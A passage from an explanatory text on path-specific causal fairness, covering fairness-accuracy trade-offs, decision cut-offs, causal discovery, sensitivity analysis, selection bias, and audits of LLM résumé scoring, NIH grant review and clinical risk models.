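Plečko and Bareinboim call their choice of allowed paths arbitrary, so they also tried the alternatives. Allowing neither criminal history nor age and sex brought the predictions closest to statistical parity, and allowing all three brought them closest to predictive parity. Accuracy rose as the predictions moved towards predictive parity.

### The cost in accuracy

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) measure how much closing each path increases prediction error. They call this increase the path-specific excess loss.

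The marker example gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. One common measure of error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where illness counts as 1 and no illness as 0. The best score uses both marker and group, and its error is 0.1434. Omitting group raises the error to 0.1442. Omitting the marker as well, so that everyone gets a score of 20%, raises it to 0.1600. Almost all of the improvement over that uniform score comes from the legitimate path, so a hospital could stop using group and lose very little accuracy.

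How much removing an effect reduces predictive performance depends on which other effects have already been removed. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore average over all six orders of removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects. For COMPAS, removing the indirect effect through criminal history lowered AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by about 12%. Removing the spurious effect through age and sex lowered it by about 6%, and removing the direct effect lowered it by almost nothing.

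They also divide the reduction in the gap by the loss in accuracy for each path. For COMPAS, removing the effect through criminal history narrowed the gap by 5 points, and removing the effect through age and sex narrowed it by 3. But age and sex gave more reduction per unit of lost accuracy. This ratio is useful for comparing paths already regarded as unfair, although a path with a high ratio may be legitimate.

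Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict once fairness is defined causally. They measure accuracy in predicting the recorded outcome, and losing some of that accuracy can be harmless. Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley data so that admissions favoured men. A program that used sex predicted the altered decisions with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for one that used only department and 67.1% for their own method. Their method lost accuracy because it did not reproduce the favouritism they had added, so the loss would matter only to a university that wanted to keep favouring men.

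### From a score to a decision

Applying a cut-off to a fair score can lead to unfair decisions. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. With no other information, the best score is 49% for every woman and 51% for every man. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 50%, it hires all of the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

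If the standard fairness model holds, group membership has the same effect on the best possible score as on the true outcome along each path. Any additional effect on the decisions therefore comes from the cut-off, and an analyst can measure how much the cut-off adds along each path.

A cut-off can also shrink a gap. Both versions of the small Berkeley model had a 14-point gap, which came from department choice in one and from favouritism in the other. Suppose the university admits everyone whose predicted chance of admission is at least 50%. In both versions, it admits all the science applicants and none of the arts applicants. The gap from department choice grows to 20 points, because 70% of men and 50% of women choose science, while the gap from favouritism disappears, because men and women choose science equally often in that version.

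In the marker example, the choice of baseline affects who gets treated only at some cut-offs. If a doctor treats everyone with a risk above 20%, all four scores in the table lead to the same decisions, with 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 treated. At a cut-off of 33%, the score that fixes the direct path at group 0 leads to no treatment for anyone, while the other three still lead to treatment for every carrier.

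Plecko and Bareinboim argue that regulators need to pay attention to this kind of amplification, which an auditor who checks only the scores will miss.

### Worse for everyone?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a more fundamental objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They prove that causal fairness constraints almost always lead to policies that are worse for every goal the decision-makers have.

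Their main example is a college with limited places. The college wants students who will graduate, and it may also want more students from an underrepresented group. Race (A) affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. It regards the influence of race through preparation as legitimate, but forbids the path from opportunities directly to the test score, for example through coaching.

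In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy that satisfied this constraint was a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of admission. To see why a lottery is bad for both goals, suppose a college has 100 places and 200 applicants, half of whom are from the underrepresented group. That group has 40 well-prepared applicants, and the other has 60. If admitted, 90% of the well-prepared applicants and 50% of the rest will graduate. A lottery admits on average 50 students from each group, and 70 of the 100 graduate. The college could instead admit 51 applicants from the underrepresented group, including all 40 who are well prepared, and 49 well-prepared applicants from the other group. About 86 would graduate, and the class would be slightly more diverse.

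The general theorem covers path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, under these main assumptions:

- The decision-makers agree on who is worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They differ only in how much weight they give to group membership.
- Applicants' value to the college varies continuously, so there are no large ties.
- An applicant's value as a member of one group does not fix what it would be as a member of the other.
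- The fairness condition has to hold separately for at least two kinds of applicant.

The proof has three steps. First, if no other policy is better for every decision-maker, a policy must use a cut-off in each group, because every decision-maker dislikes admitting a weaker applicant over a stronger one from the same group. Second, applying the fairness condition to one kind of applicant ties the groups' cut-offs together, and the number of places then fixes them, which leaves at most one policy. Third, that policy must also satisfy the fairness condition for the other kinds of applicant. It could do so only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would make it fail. In this sense the result holds for "almost every" population.

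A second theorem explains the lottery. Here the college must be fair to every group of applicants with the same race and test score. For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, that chance must equal the average chance of the people they could have been as members of the other group. If they could have had any test score, all of those people must also have the highest chance, because otherwise the average would be lower. The same argument then applies to everyone else. Adding the applicant's age to the record wouldn't help much, because the college could then admit people by age alone.

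One possible reply concerns the third assumption. If race lowers every score by the same amount c, the college can satisfy the constraint with cut-offs that differ by c, as Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge. They think such regular effects are rare. But the linear correction assumes a constant effect of this kind, and fairadapt also makes a person's value in one group determine their value in the other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these models, but this makes the unverifiable assumption about ranks even more important.

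Another reason the constraint leads to a lottery is that the college's only evidence of preparation is a test it distrusts. Preparation is not affected along the forbidden path, so if the college could measure it directly, the second theorem would allow admission by preparation.

Another reply is that the theorem compares policies only by their outcomes, namely how many students graduate and which groups they come from. It leaves out the view that each applicant has a right not to lose a place because of race. The Supreme Court took a similar view of the promotion exam in *Connecticut v. Teal*. The policies with better outcomes may also be unlawful, because they can require a different cut-off for each race.

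The objection also applies to non-causal criteria, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds. They recommend choosing the policy with the best expected consequences and including any preference for diversity among the goals. They admit this requires estimating the effects of decisions and finding out what people want. The approach also requires people to roughly agree on the goals, and disputes about discrimination often start because people disagree about them.

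The theorems are a good reason to check how a causal constraint affects the people it is supposed to help before imposing it. They matter less to a court deciding whether an existing policy discriminates.

### Stories from language models

In October 2026, *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* extended these methods from predictions to text. A prediction has one outcome, but a language model may produce several that influence one another. In the paper's example, an analyst wants fictional applicants to test an employment service. The prompt gives a person's sex and age, and the model writes a story that includes education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the effects that run through education.

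The method does most of its work before the language model writes anything:

1. One language model picks out the variables in the request.
2. The program estimates how these variables go together in a real population, using survey data.
3. It takes a causal graph from a collection, or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove, and fairadapt changes the population data accordingly.
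5. The program draws a person from the adapted population and puts that person's details into the prompt. The language model writes the story, and the program checks that the details are right.

A user can also predict in the reverse direction, for example by inferring the sex of a 40-year-old graduate who earns $52,000. If the user has removed every effect of sex, the prediction depends on the person's age but not on education or salary. The paper proves this under the assumptions of the causal graph.

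The researchers tested four language models on three US surveys and one artificial population. When they removed all the effects, the 95% interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed effects through education in the artificial population, part of the salary gap remained, as it should.

If a legitimate mediator has a cause that A also influences, the user generally has to accept that cause too. Otherwise the data may not determine the effect, which is the recanting-witness problem again. In the hiring graph, a user who accepts work experience must also accept education, because education influences experience.

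The method needs good population data and a credible graph, and an expert may need to revise a graph proposed by a language model. It also corrects only the attributes in the story. A model could give a man and a woman the same job and salary and still describe him as ambitious and her as caring. According to the paper, the method doesn't guarantee text free of stereotypes.

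## How are the causal graph and the choice of legitimate paths checked?

An auditor who reports that half of a gap runs through a legitimate mediator can be wrong about the causal graph, the estimate or the mediator's legitimacy. At Berkeley, the graph is wrong if an unrecorded factor, such as technical skill, influences both where people apply and whether they get in. Even with the right graph, an estimate for department 2 could be far off, because only 25 women applied there. And people who accept both the graph and the estimate can disagree about whether department choice justifies the gap.

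Data can refute a causal graph, for example by showing that two variables are related when the graph implies that they are independent. But Kilbertus and colleagues proved that different graphs can fit the same data, so data often can't identify the right one. Once the graph is settled, more data and better methods improve the estimate. Data can't determine whether a path should be labeled legitimate, but they can test a factual reason for the label, such as the claim that people with a certificate do better work.

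### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery programs estimate the arrows from the data. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are independent once certain others are held fixed. It then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. GES searches for a simple graph that fits the data well by adding and removing arrows. FCI works like PC but allows for hidden common causes, so it leaves more directions undetermined.

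The directions of the arrows are hard to infer from data because different graphs can imply the same independences. If education affects salary only through occupation, education and salary are independent among people with the same occupation. The same is true if salary affects education only through occupation, or if occupation influences both of the others. An analyst can rule out some of these graphs because most people finish their education before they start their job, but the analyst can't learn that order from the correlations.

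In *Causal Humility* (October 2026), Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues ran all three programs on UCI Adult, a standard dataset of US incomes. PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several more paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES also found the direct arrow from sex, but no directed path from race to salary. FCI found a fully directed path to salary only from marital status, and none from sex, race or age.

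An auditor who had used only GES might have reported that race does not affect pay. Zanna and colleagues point out that this claims much more than "this program found no path from race in these data". The dataset has no variables for inherited wealth, discrimination or unequal access to good schools, so no program could have found paths through them. (The comparison doesn't show that the three graphs are equally believable. Someone who knows the labour market might reject one of them at once.)

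A causal discovery method can get nearly every arrow right and still miss the one that the fairness question depends on. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) tests a method that asks a language model for the graph. In its case study, sex affects the score on a cognitive test through brain volume. The method found the arrow from brain volume to the test score in every run, but the arrow from sex to brain volume appeared in only one of fifteen candidate graphs and in none of the final ones. That is only one of the graph's nineteen arrows, but without it the graph shows no effect of sex on the score. None of the other discovery methods in the study reliably found the path either.

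The language model's failed runs also all made the same error: they showed no effect of sex. If other discovery methods fail like this, auditors who rely on them will clear too many systems.

*Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) reports a better result on an artificial dataset with known true arrows, modelled on UCI Adult. Its method, which also uses a language model, was the only one in the comparison to find the direct paths from both sex and race to income without adding a false one from age. But language models are trained on a lot of text about pay gaps, so the method may do less well on a subject that people seldom write about. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares discovery programs on heart-failure data by working out which variables carry the effect under each graph. This comparison is more useful to an auditor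 than the share of arrows a program gets right.

### Causal Cards

Warnings about the graph tend to get lost when a technical report becomes a one-line summary for managers. Zanna and colleagues propose attaching a short document, a Causal Card, to every causal claim about fairness. It has six entries:

- the decision and the exact claim
- the graph or graphs that the analyst considered
- the assumptions and omissions that could change the result, including which paths the analyst treated as permissible
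- whether the result holds under plausible alternatives
- the status of the claim, which is "stable", "assumption-sensitive" or "unresolved"
- what the institution does in response

Each claim gets its own status, because the same graph can give strong support for one path and little for another. The sample card for UCI Adult lists the status as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" because no path from a protected attribute to salary is fully directed in all three graphs.

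The institution's response has its own entry because an unresolved claim doesn't determine what the institution should do. A hospital might suspend a program that could be harming patients even though nobody has established the cause, while a bank might keep using a program and monitor it more closely.

The weak point in Zanna and colleagues' approach is that it has no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible. An employer could add far-fetched graphs until every claim against it counted as unresolved, and then do nothing. Zanna and colleagues recognize that institutions may understate uncertainty when they want approval and exaggerate it when they want to delay a remedy. They have not tested whether the cards change anyone's decisions.

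### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing important is missing from the data. In the earlier marker example, group 0 carriers have a 30% risk and non-carriers have a 10% risk, and the marker is 30 percentage points more common in group 1. With no hidden factor, the natural indirect effect is 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points.

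Now suppose that an unrecorded exposure raises the risk by γ points. In group 0, the share of people with the exposure is higher among carriers than among non-carriers, by δ. If the exposure is equally common in both groups, and its effect simply adds to the marker's, then γδ of the 20-point difference comes from the exposure. The indirect effect is

NIE = 0.3 × (20 − γδ).

| Exposure raises the risk by (γ) | Difference in exposure between carriers and non-carriers (δ) | Effect through the marker |
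|---|---|---|
| 0 points | any | 6 points |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 4.5 points |
| 20 points | 0.5 | 3 points |
| 20 points | 1 | 0 points |

The last row is the earlier case of the harmless protein. The gap between the groups is 12 points in every row, so when fewer points are attributed to the marker, more are attributed to the other paths. If those paths are illegitimate, a hidden factor of this kind makes a system look fairer than it is.

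We can't tell from the data which row is true, but we can compare the rows with factors that were recorded. Suppose smoking is the strongest known risk factor and raises the risk by 10 points, and the smoking rate is 30 percentage points higher among carriers. Then γδ = 10 × 0.3 = 3. A hidden factor would need a γδ of 20, nearly seven times as much, to explain away the marker's apparent effect. This is reassuring if the researchers measured the obvious causes of the disease, but much less so if they used whatever was already in the database.

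*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) applies sensitivity analysis to two other problems. The recorded outcome may only stand in for the one of interest, as arrests do for crimes, and the dataset may leave some people out.

### Records of selected people

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and half of each group is skilled. The company hires every skilled applicant and half of the unskilled men, but no unskilled women. Later it promotes 60% of its skilled employees and 20% of the others, regardless of sex. An auditor who has only the staff records, which don't include skill, will find that the company promoted 60% of the women and 47% of the men. This gap comes from the discrimination against women in hiring, but to the auditor it looks like discrimination against men in promotion.

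The usual causal models of fairness rule this out by assumption. Fawkes and colleagues explain that these models treat the groups in the data like the two arms of a randomized trial. For sex, this means that the men in the data would look just like the women in the data if they had been women. Birth sex is close to random, so the assumption is reasonable for a whole population, but it is much less reasonable for people whom an employer or a college has already selected.

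In some datasets the assumption is provably false. Let S = 1 if a person is in the data, A = 1 for men and 0 for women, and V the rest of the person's record. The assumption implies that

P(S_{A←1} = 1 | V = v, A = 0) = P(S = 1 | V = v, A = 0) × P(S = 1 | A = 1) / P(S = 1 | A = 0).

The left-hand side is the probability that women with record v would have been in the data if they had been men. UCI Adult includes everyone in a census sample who meets certain rules, such as working some hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman in the sample who meets the rules is certain to be included. Women overall are about 0.48 times as likely as men to be in the dataset. The formula therefore gives the women who meet the rules a probability of 1/0.48, or about 2.1, of being included if they had been men. A probability can't exceed 1, so no model of the usual kind can be right about what these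 people would have been like with a different sex.

(Passing this test would not show that a model is right. Fawkes and colleagues don't apply it to race, because a child's race goes along with the family's income and neighbourhood, which makes the comparison with a trial far-fetched from the start.)

Chiappa and Gillam, and Nabi and Shpitser, both tested their methods on UCI Adult. Their accuracy figures are still valid, but the data are no longer guaranteed to determine the path-specific effects they set out to remove. A program that is counterfactually fair according to such a model is guaranteed only statistical parity among the people in the dataset.

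One way to avoid asking who else would have applied is to imagine changing a person's sex only at the moment of application, like changing the entry on the form in Pearl's thought experiment. But education and work experience come before the application, so they stay the same, and only the direct path can be studied.

The harm caused by selecting people into the data depends on what the selection was based on. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyze this for the best possible predictor that uses both the recorded variables and group membership. If a bank chose its borrowers by recorded income alone, the predictor learned from those borrowers also works for the people the bank turned away. If selection depends on the outcome as well as on the group or the recorded variables, the same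 score can correspond to different risks in different groups once the predictor is used on everyone. Comparing error rates within the selected data will not reveal this, and tests of conditional independence can mislead too, unless the auditor knows or assumes how people got into the data.

### Sixty thousand fictional applicants

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by creating the data. Real résumés rarely state the applicant's race, so researchers often insert names that suggest race or sex into existing résumés. But this breaks the connection between race or sex and qualifications, which a causal audit needs to measure. *PopResume* therefore generated 60,884 fictional applicants for five occupations (nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers).

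The team drew each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, and estimated years of experience from a long-running study of households. They assigned first names by sex and age, and surnames by race, in the proportions found in official records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé. For the audit, they labeled education and experience as legitimate mediators, and names and addresses as proxies.

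Four language models were given the résumés as text, and four models that can process images were given them as pictures, with and without a photo of the applicant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was in both groups, so there were seven models in total, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model scored applicants' suitability from 0 to 100. With four models for each of the three formats, five occupations and two protected attributes (sex and race), there were 120 cases. The effects through qualifications and through proxies depend on which the analyst changes first, so the team calculated them in both orders and took the average.

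| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé had no photo and did not state sex or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel, leaving no clear total effect | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through names and addresses only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

Effects along different paths can cancel out. In GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers, men and women had almost the same average, but men gained 1.6 points through their qualifications, lost 0.8 through names and addresses, and lost another 0.9 directly. An auditor who compared only the averages would have missed all three effects.

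Most of the effects were small. None of the 49 direct effects exceeded 5.5 points out of 100, and of the 26 that concerned sex, 15 favoured men and 11 favoured women. Adding a photo made the direct effect noticeably larger in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest change was in one model's scores for construction labourers, where men's direct advantage rose from 0.1 points to 7.4.

The qualification effects depend on which people from the census survey are included. The analysis used only people who already had jobs in each occupation, so the women among the software developers are those who were hired and stayed. Women who apply for such jobs may have different qualifications.

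### A direct effect of something nobody stated

The 49 direct effects are puzzling because the models had no direct access to sex or race. Everything in a résumé without a photo comes from the name, state, education, experience and age, plus details set by rules that don't use sex or race. If the analyst holds all of these exactly fixed, changing the applicant's sex changes nothing on the page, so the true direct effect must be zero.

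*PopResume* explains the 49 cases by saying that the models infer sex or race from names or education and then use that inference. This may well be how the models work, but in the causal graph that influence runs along A → name → Ŷ, which the audit has already labelled a proxy path. It is unclear why the analysis counts it as direct.

The most likely reason is that the analysis holds categories of names fixed rather than the exact names. There are too many names to estimate an effect for each, so the team sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, using a 75% cut-off. They also sorted first names by the age group associated with them. They grouped surnames into four categories, states into four regions, and seven levels of education into three.

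An invented example shows how this can create a direct effect. The female-typical category contains 900 women called Mary, and 80 women and 20 men called Robin. A program scores them only by name, giving every Mary 60 points and every Robin 65. The men average 65 points and the women 60.4, so an analyst who knows only the category finds a direct effect of 4.6 points in favour of men.

Chance can't explain most of the 49 cases, since with 95% intervals about 4 of 80 would show an effect by accident. Errors in the statistical model could account for some, especially since few men have female-typical names and those few get much of the weight in the calculation. *PopResume* doesn't test either explanation. A simple check would be to score the résumés with a rule that uses only the exact name and see whether the method still reports a direct effect. *PopResume* suggests a similar check for future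 work, in which programs are built with a known bias along one path to see whether the method recovers it.

The 49 cases are therefore evidence that the models respond to something related to sex or race, but not that they respond to sex or race apart from everything on the page. An auditor also can't simply add the direct effects to the proxy effects, because the middle category of education combines two-year and four-year degrees. If men and women in that category hold different degrees, the direct effect will also include part of a legitimate one.

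### Grant proposals at the NIH

An audit of real decisions can only use the records that exist. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists review proposals for medical research funding. Reviewers first give each proposal a preliminary overall score, and the panel then discusses only the better-scoring half, roughly. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals*, studied proposals from 2014 to 2016 for the NIH's main research grant. Panels discussed about 56% of proposals from white applicants and 44% of those from Black applicants, a gap the study put at 12.3 percentage points.

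As in the air-pollution example, the researchers equalized mediators between the groups instead of estimating an effect of race. A panel can discuss only a limited number of proposals, so a better score for one can keep another from being discussed. They therefore kept each panel's discussion rate at its actual level.

Equalizing the preliminary scores left a gap of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 2.9. Equalizing the applicants' degrees, career stages and institutions made little difference, and the same was true of scientific area and of whether a proposal was a resubmission.

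These results assume that no unrecorded feature of a proposal influences both its score and the panel's choice. Prakash and colleagues say nobody can verify this assumption. They also had no data on applicants' publications or professional networks, which other studies have linked to the funding gap.

The main finding is not very surprising, because panels choose mostly by the preliminary score, but it was not guaranteed, since any reviewer without a conflict of interest can rescue a low-scoring proposal. It shows the NIH that the gap arises before the panel chooses, but not whether the scores are a legitimate mediator. That depends on whether they reflect the quality of the science or the reviewers' view of the applicant, and two experiments gave different results. Removing names from 1,200 proposals halved the difference in average scores between Black and white applicants. Swapping the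 names on 48 otherwise identical proposals had little or no effect.

The study also handles an uncertain graph well, by testing its conclusion under two alternatives. In January 2025 the NIH replaced two of its nine-point ratings, for the investigator and the research environment, with a single judgment of whether there are gaps, partly to reduce the influence of reputation. Nobody knows exactly how reviewers combine their ratings into an overall score, so Prakash and colleagues applied a similar change to the old ratings under two different graphs. In one, reviewers judge all the criteria at once. In the other, they form the overall score first and rate the research methods afterwards. Under the first graph the racial gap hardly changed. Under the second it changed a little, depending on how strict reviewers were, but not substantially at realistic levels of strictness. The conclusion that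 the reform will do little to reduce the gap therefore holds under both graphs.

### Predictions from health records

Hospital records contain hundreds or thousands of possible mediators, which makes even the estimated effects hard to trust. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, tested estimators on artificial records for which they knew the true effects. With 500 or more mediators, even doubly robust estimators, like the one in the ventilation study, had large errors. Keeping only the variables that best predicted the outcome reduced the errors most. The test doesn't check the graph, because the artificial records follow the standard fairness model by design.

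They then predicted four diseases in patients already at risk, using records of 5.3 million patients at one US medical centre and insurance data on 25 million people in 11 states. For each disease they compared the direct effect on actual diagnoses with the direct effect on an ordinary model's predictions. The figures are in percentage points:

| Disease | Comparison | Direct effect on diagnoses | Direct effect on predictions |
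|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | men minus women | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Lupus | men minus women | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Black minus white | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Schizophrenia | Black minus white | 1.8 | 12.0 |

Kashyap and colleagues report that models increased the direct effect by a factor of between 2.4 and 24. The 24 is for heart attacks, where the effect on diagnoses was too small to distinguish from zero, so the ratio means little. Part of the increase may come from how they turned each predicted risk into a yes or no, using the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. For an uncommon disease, such a cut-off usually flags many more people than will fall ill. If 1% of women and 2% of men have a disease and the model flags 20% of women and 30% of men, the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 10, even if the predicted risks are accurate.

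The graph is also open to question. Kashyap and colleagues treat the number of doctor visits as a confounder. But if discrimination makes Black patients less likely to see a doctor, the number of visits is a mediator, and the part of the gap that runs through it is indirect, not spurious. This matters most for schizophrenia, where the spurious effect grew from −1.6 points in diagnoses to −6.9 points in predictions.

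Even if the graph and estimate are right, the direct effect of race on diabetes diagnoses could reflect either overdiagnosis of Black patients, which is the paper's interpretation, or a real difference in disease. The paper also cites evidence that diabetes is more common among Black Americans, probably because of poverty. The records don't measure poverty well, so that difference would also appear as a direct effect. A hospital that removed the effect might miss Black patients who need treatment.

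No single repair method worked best for every disease. Leaving race and sex out of the lupus model more than doubled the direct effect, to −8.9 points. For schizophrenia, choosing variables that predict the disease but differ little between races removed the direct effect, and accuracy was only slightly lower, at 0.758 instead of 0.759 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For diabetes, the best model with neither a direct nor an indirect effect scored 0.689, compared with 0.743 for the most accurate model. Kashyap and colleagues used published research on health disparities to choose which effects to reduce, and say that clinical experts would have to help choose the final model.

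### Testing the labels

No experiment can show that education is a fair reason for hiring someone. An analyst can, however, show how much depends on the labels by repeating the audit with different ones. In an earlier example, an employer hired only applicants with both a certificate and five years' experience, which produced a 32-point gap between men and women. Averaging over the two orders, as *PopResume* does, gives these results:

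| Mediators accepted as legitimate | Part of the gap still to justify | Range over the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and experience | 0 points | 0 |
| Certificate only | 14 points | 8 to 20 |
| Experience only | 18 points | 12 to 24 |
| Neither | 32 points | 32 |

A reader who thinks that experience unfairly penalizes mothers can look at the second row. Plečko and Bareinboim similarly tried several sets of allowed paths for COMPAS. Reporting every row also stops the employer from publishing only the row with a zero. Ten mediators would give 1,024 rows, so in practice the analyst has to vary only the labels that people seriously dispute, preferably choosing them before seeing the results.

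If an institution publicly states its reason for each label, other people can test that reason, which they can't do if it says only that a criterion is "appropriate". Philadelphia's transit police, for example, had to support their running test with evidence about the job. If an employer accepts a certificate because it predicts good work, an auditor can check whether it does so for both men and women. If a university says that applicants freely chose their departments, researchers can ask what the applicants knew about admission rates.

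People affected by a decision may know about causes that are missing from the records, such as an informal rule about who hears of a vacancy. Their views can also be unexpected, as when the patients objected more to the use of postcode in a medical calculator than to the use of race. But a survey shows only what most people accept, and a majority can accept a rule that mainly harms a minority.

There is little evidence that any of this leads to better labels. Relabelling shows whether a conclusion depends on a disputed choice, but not which choice is right. Zanna and colleagues recommend consulting affected people, but leave to future research whether these people notice important omissions that analysts miss. *PopResume* bases its labels on discrimination law and describes them as one option among several. A direct test would be to give the same case to several groups of lawyers, managers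 and applicants, have each group label the mediators independently, and see whether the groups agree more after reading one another's reasons.
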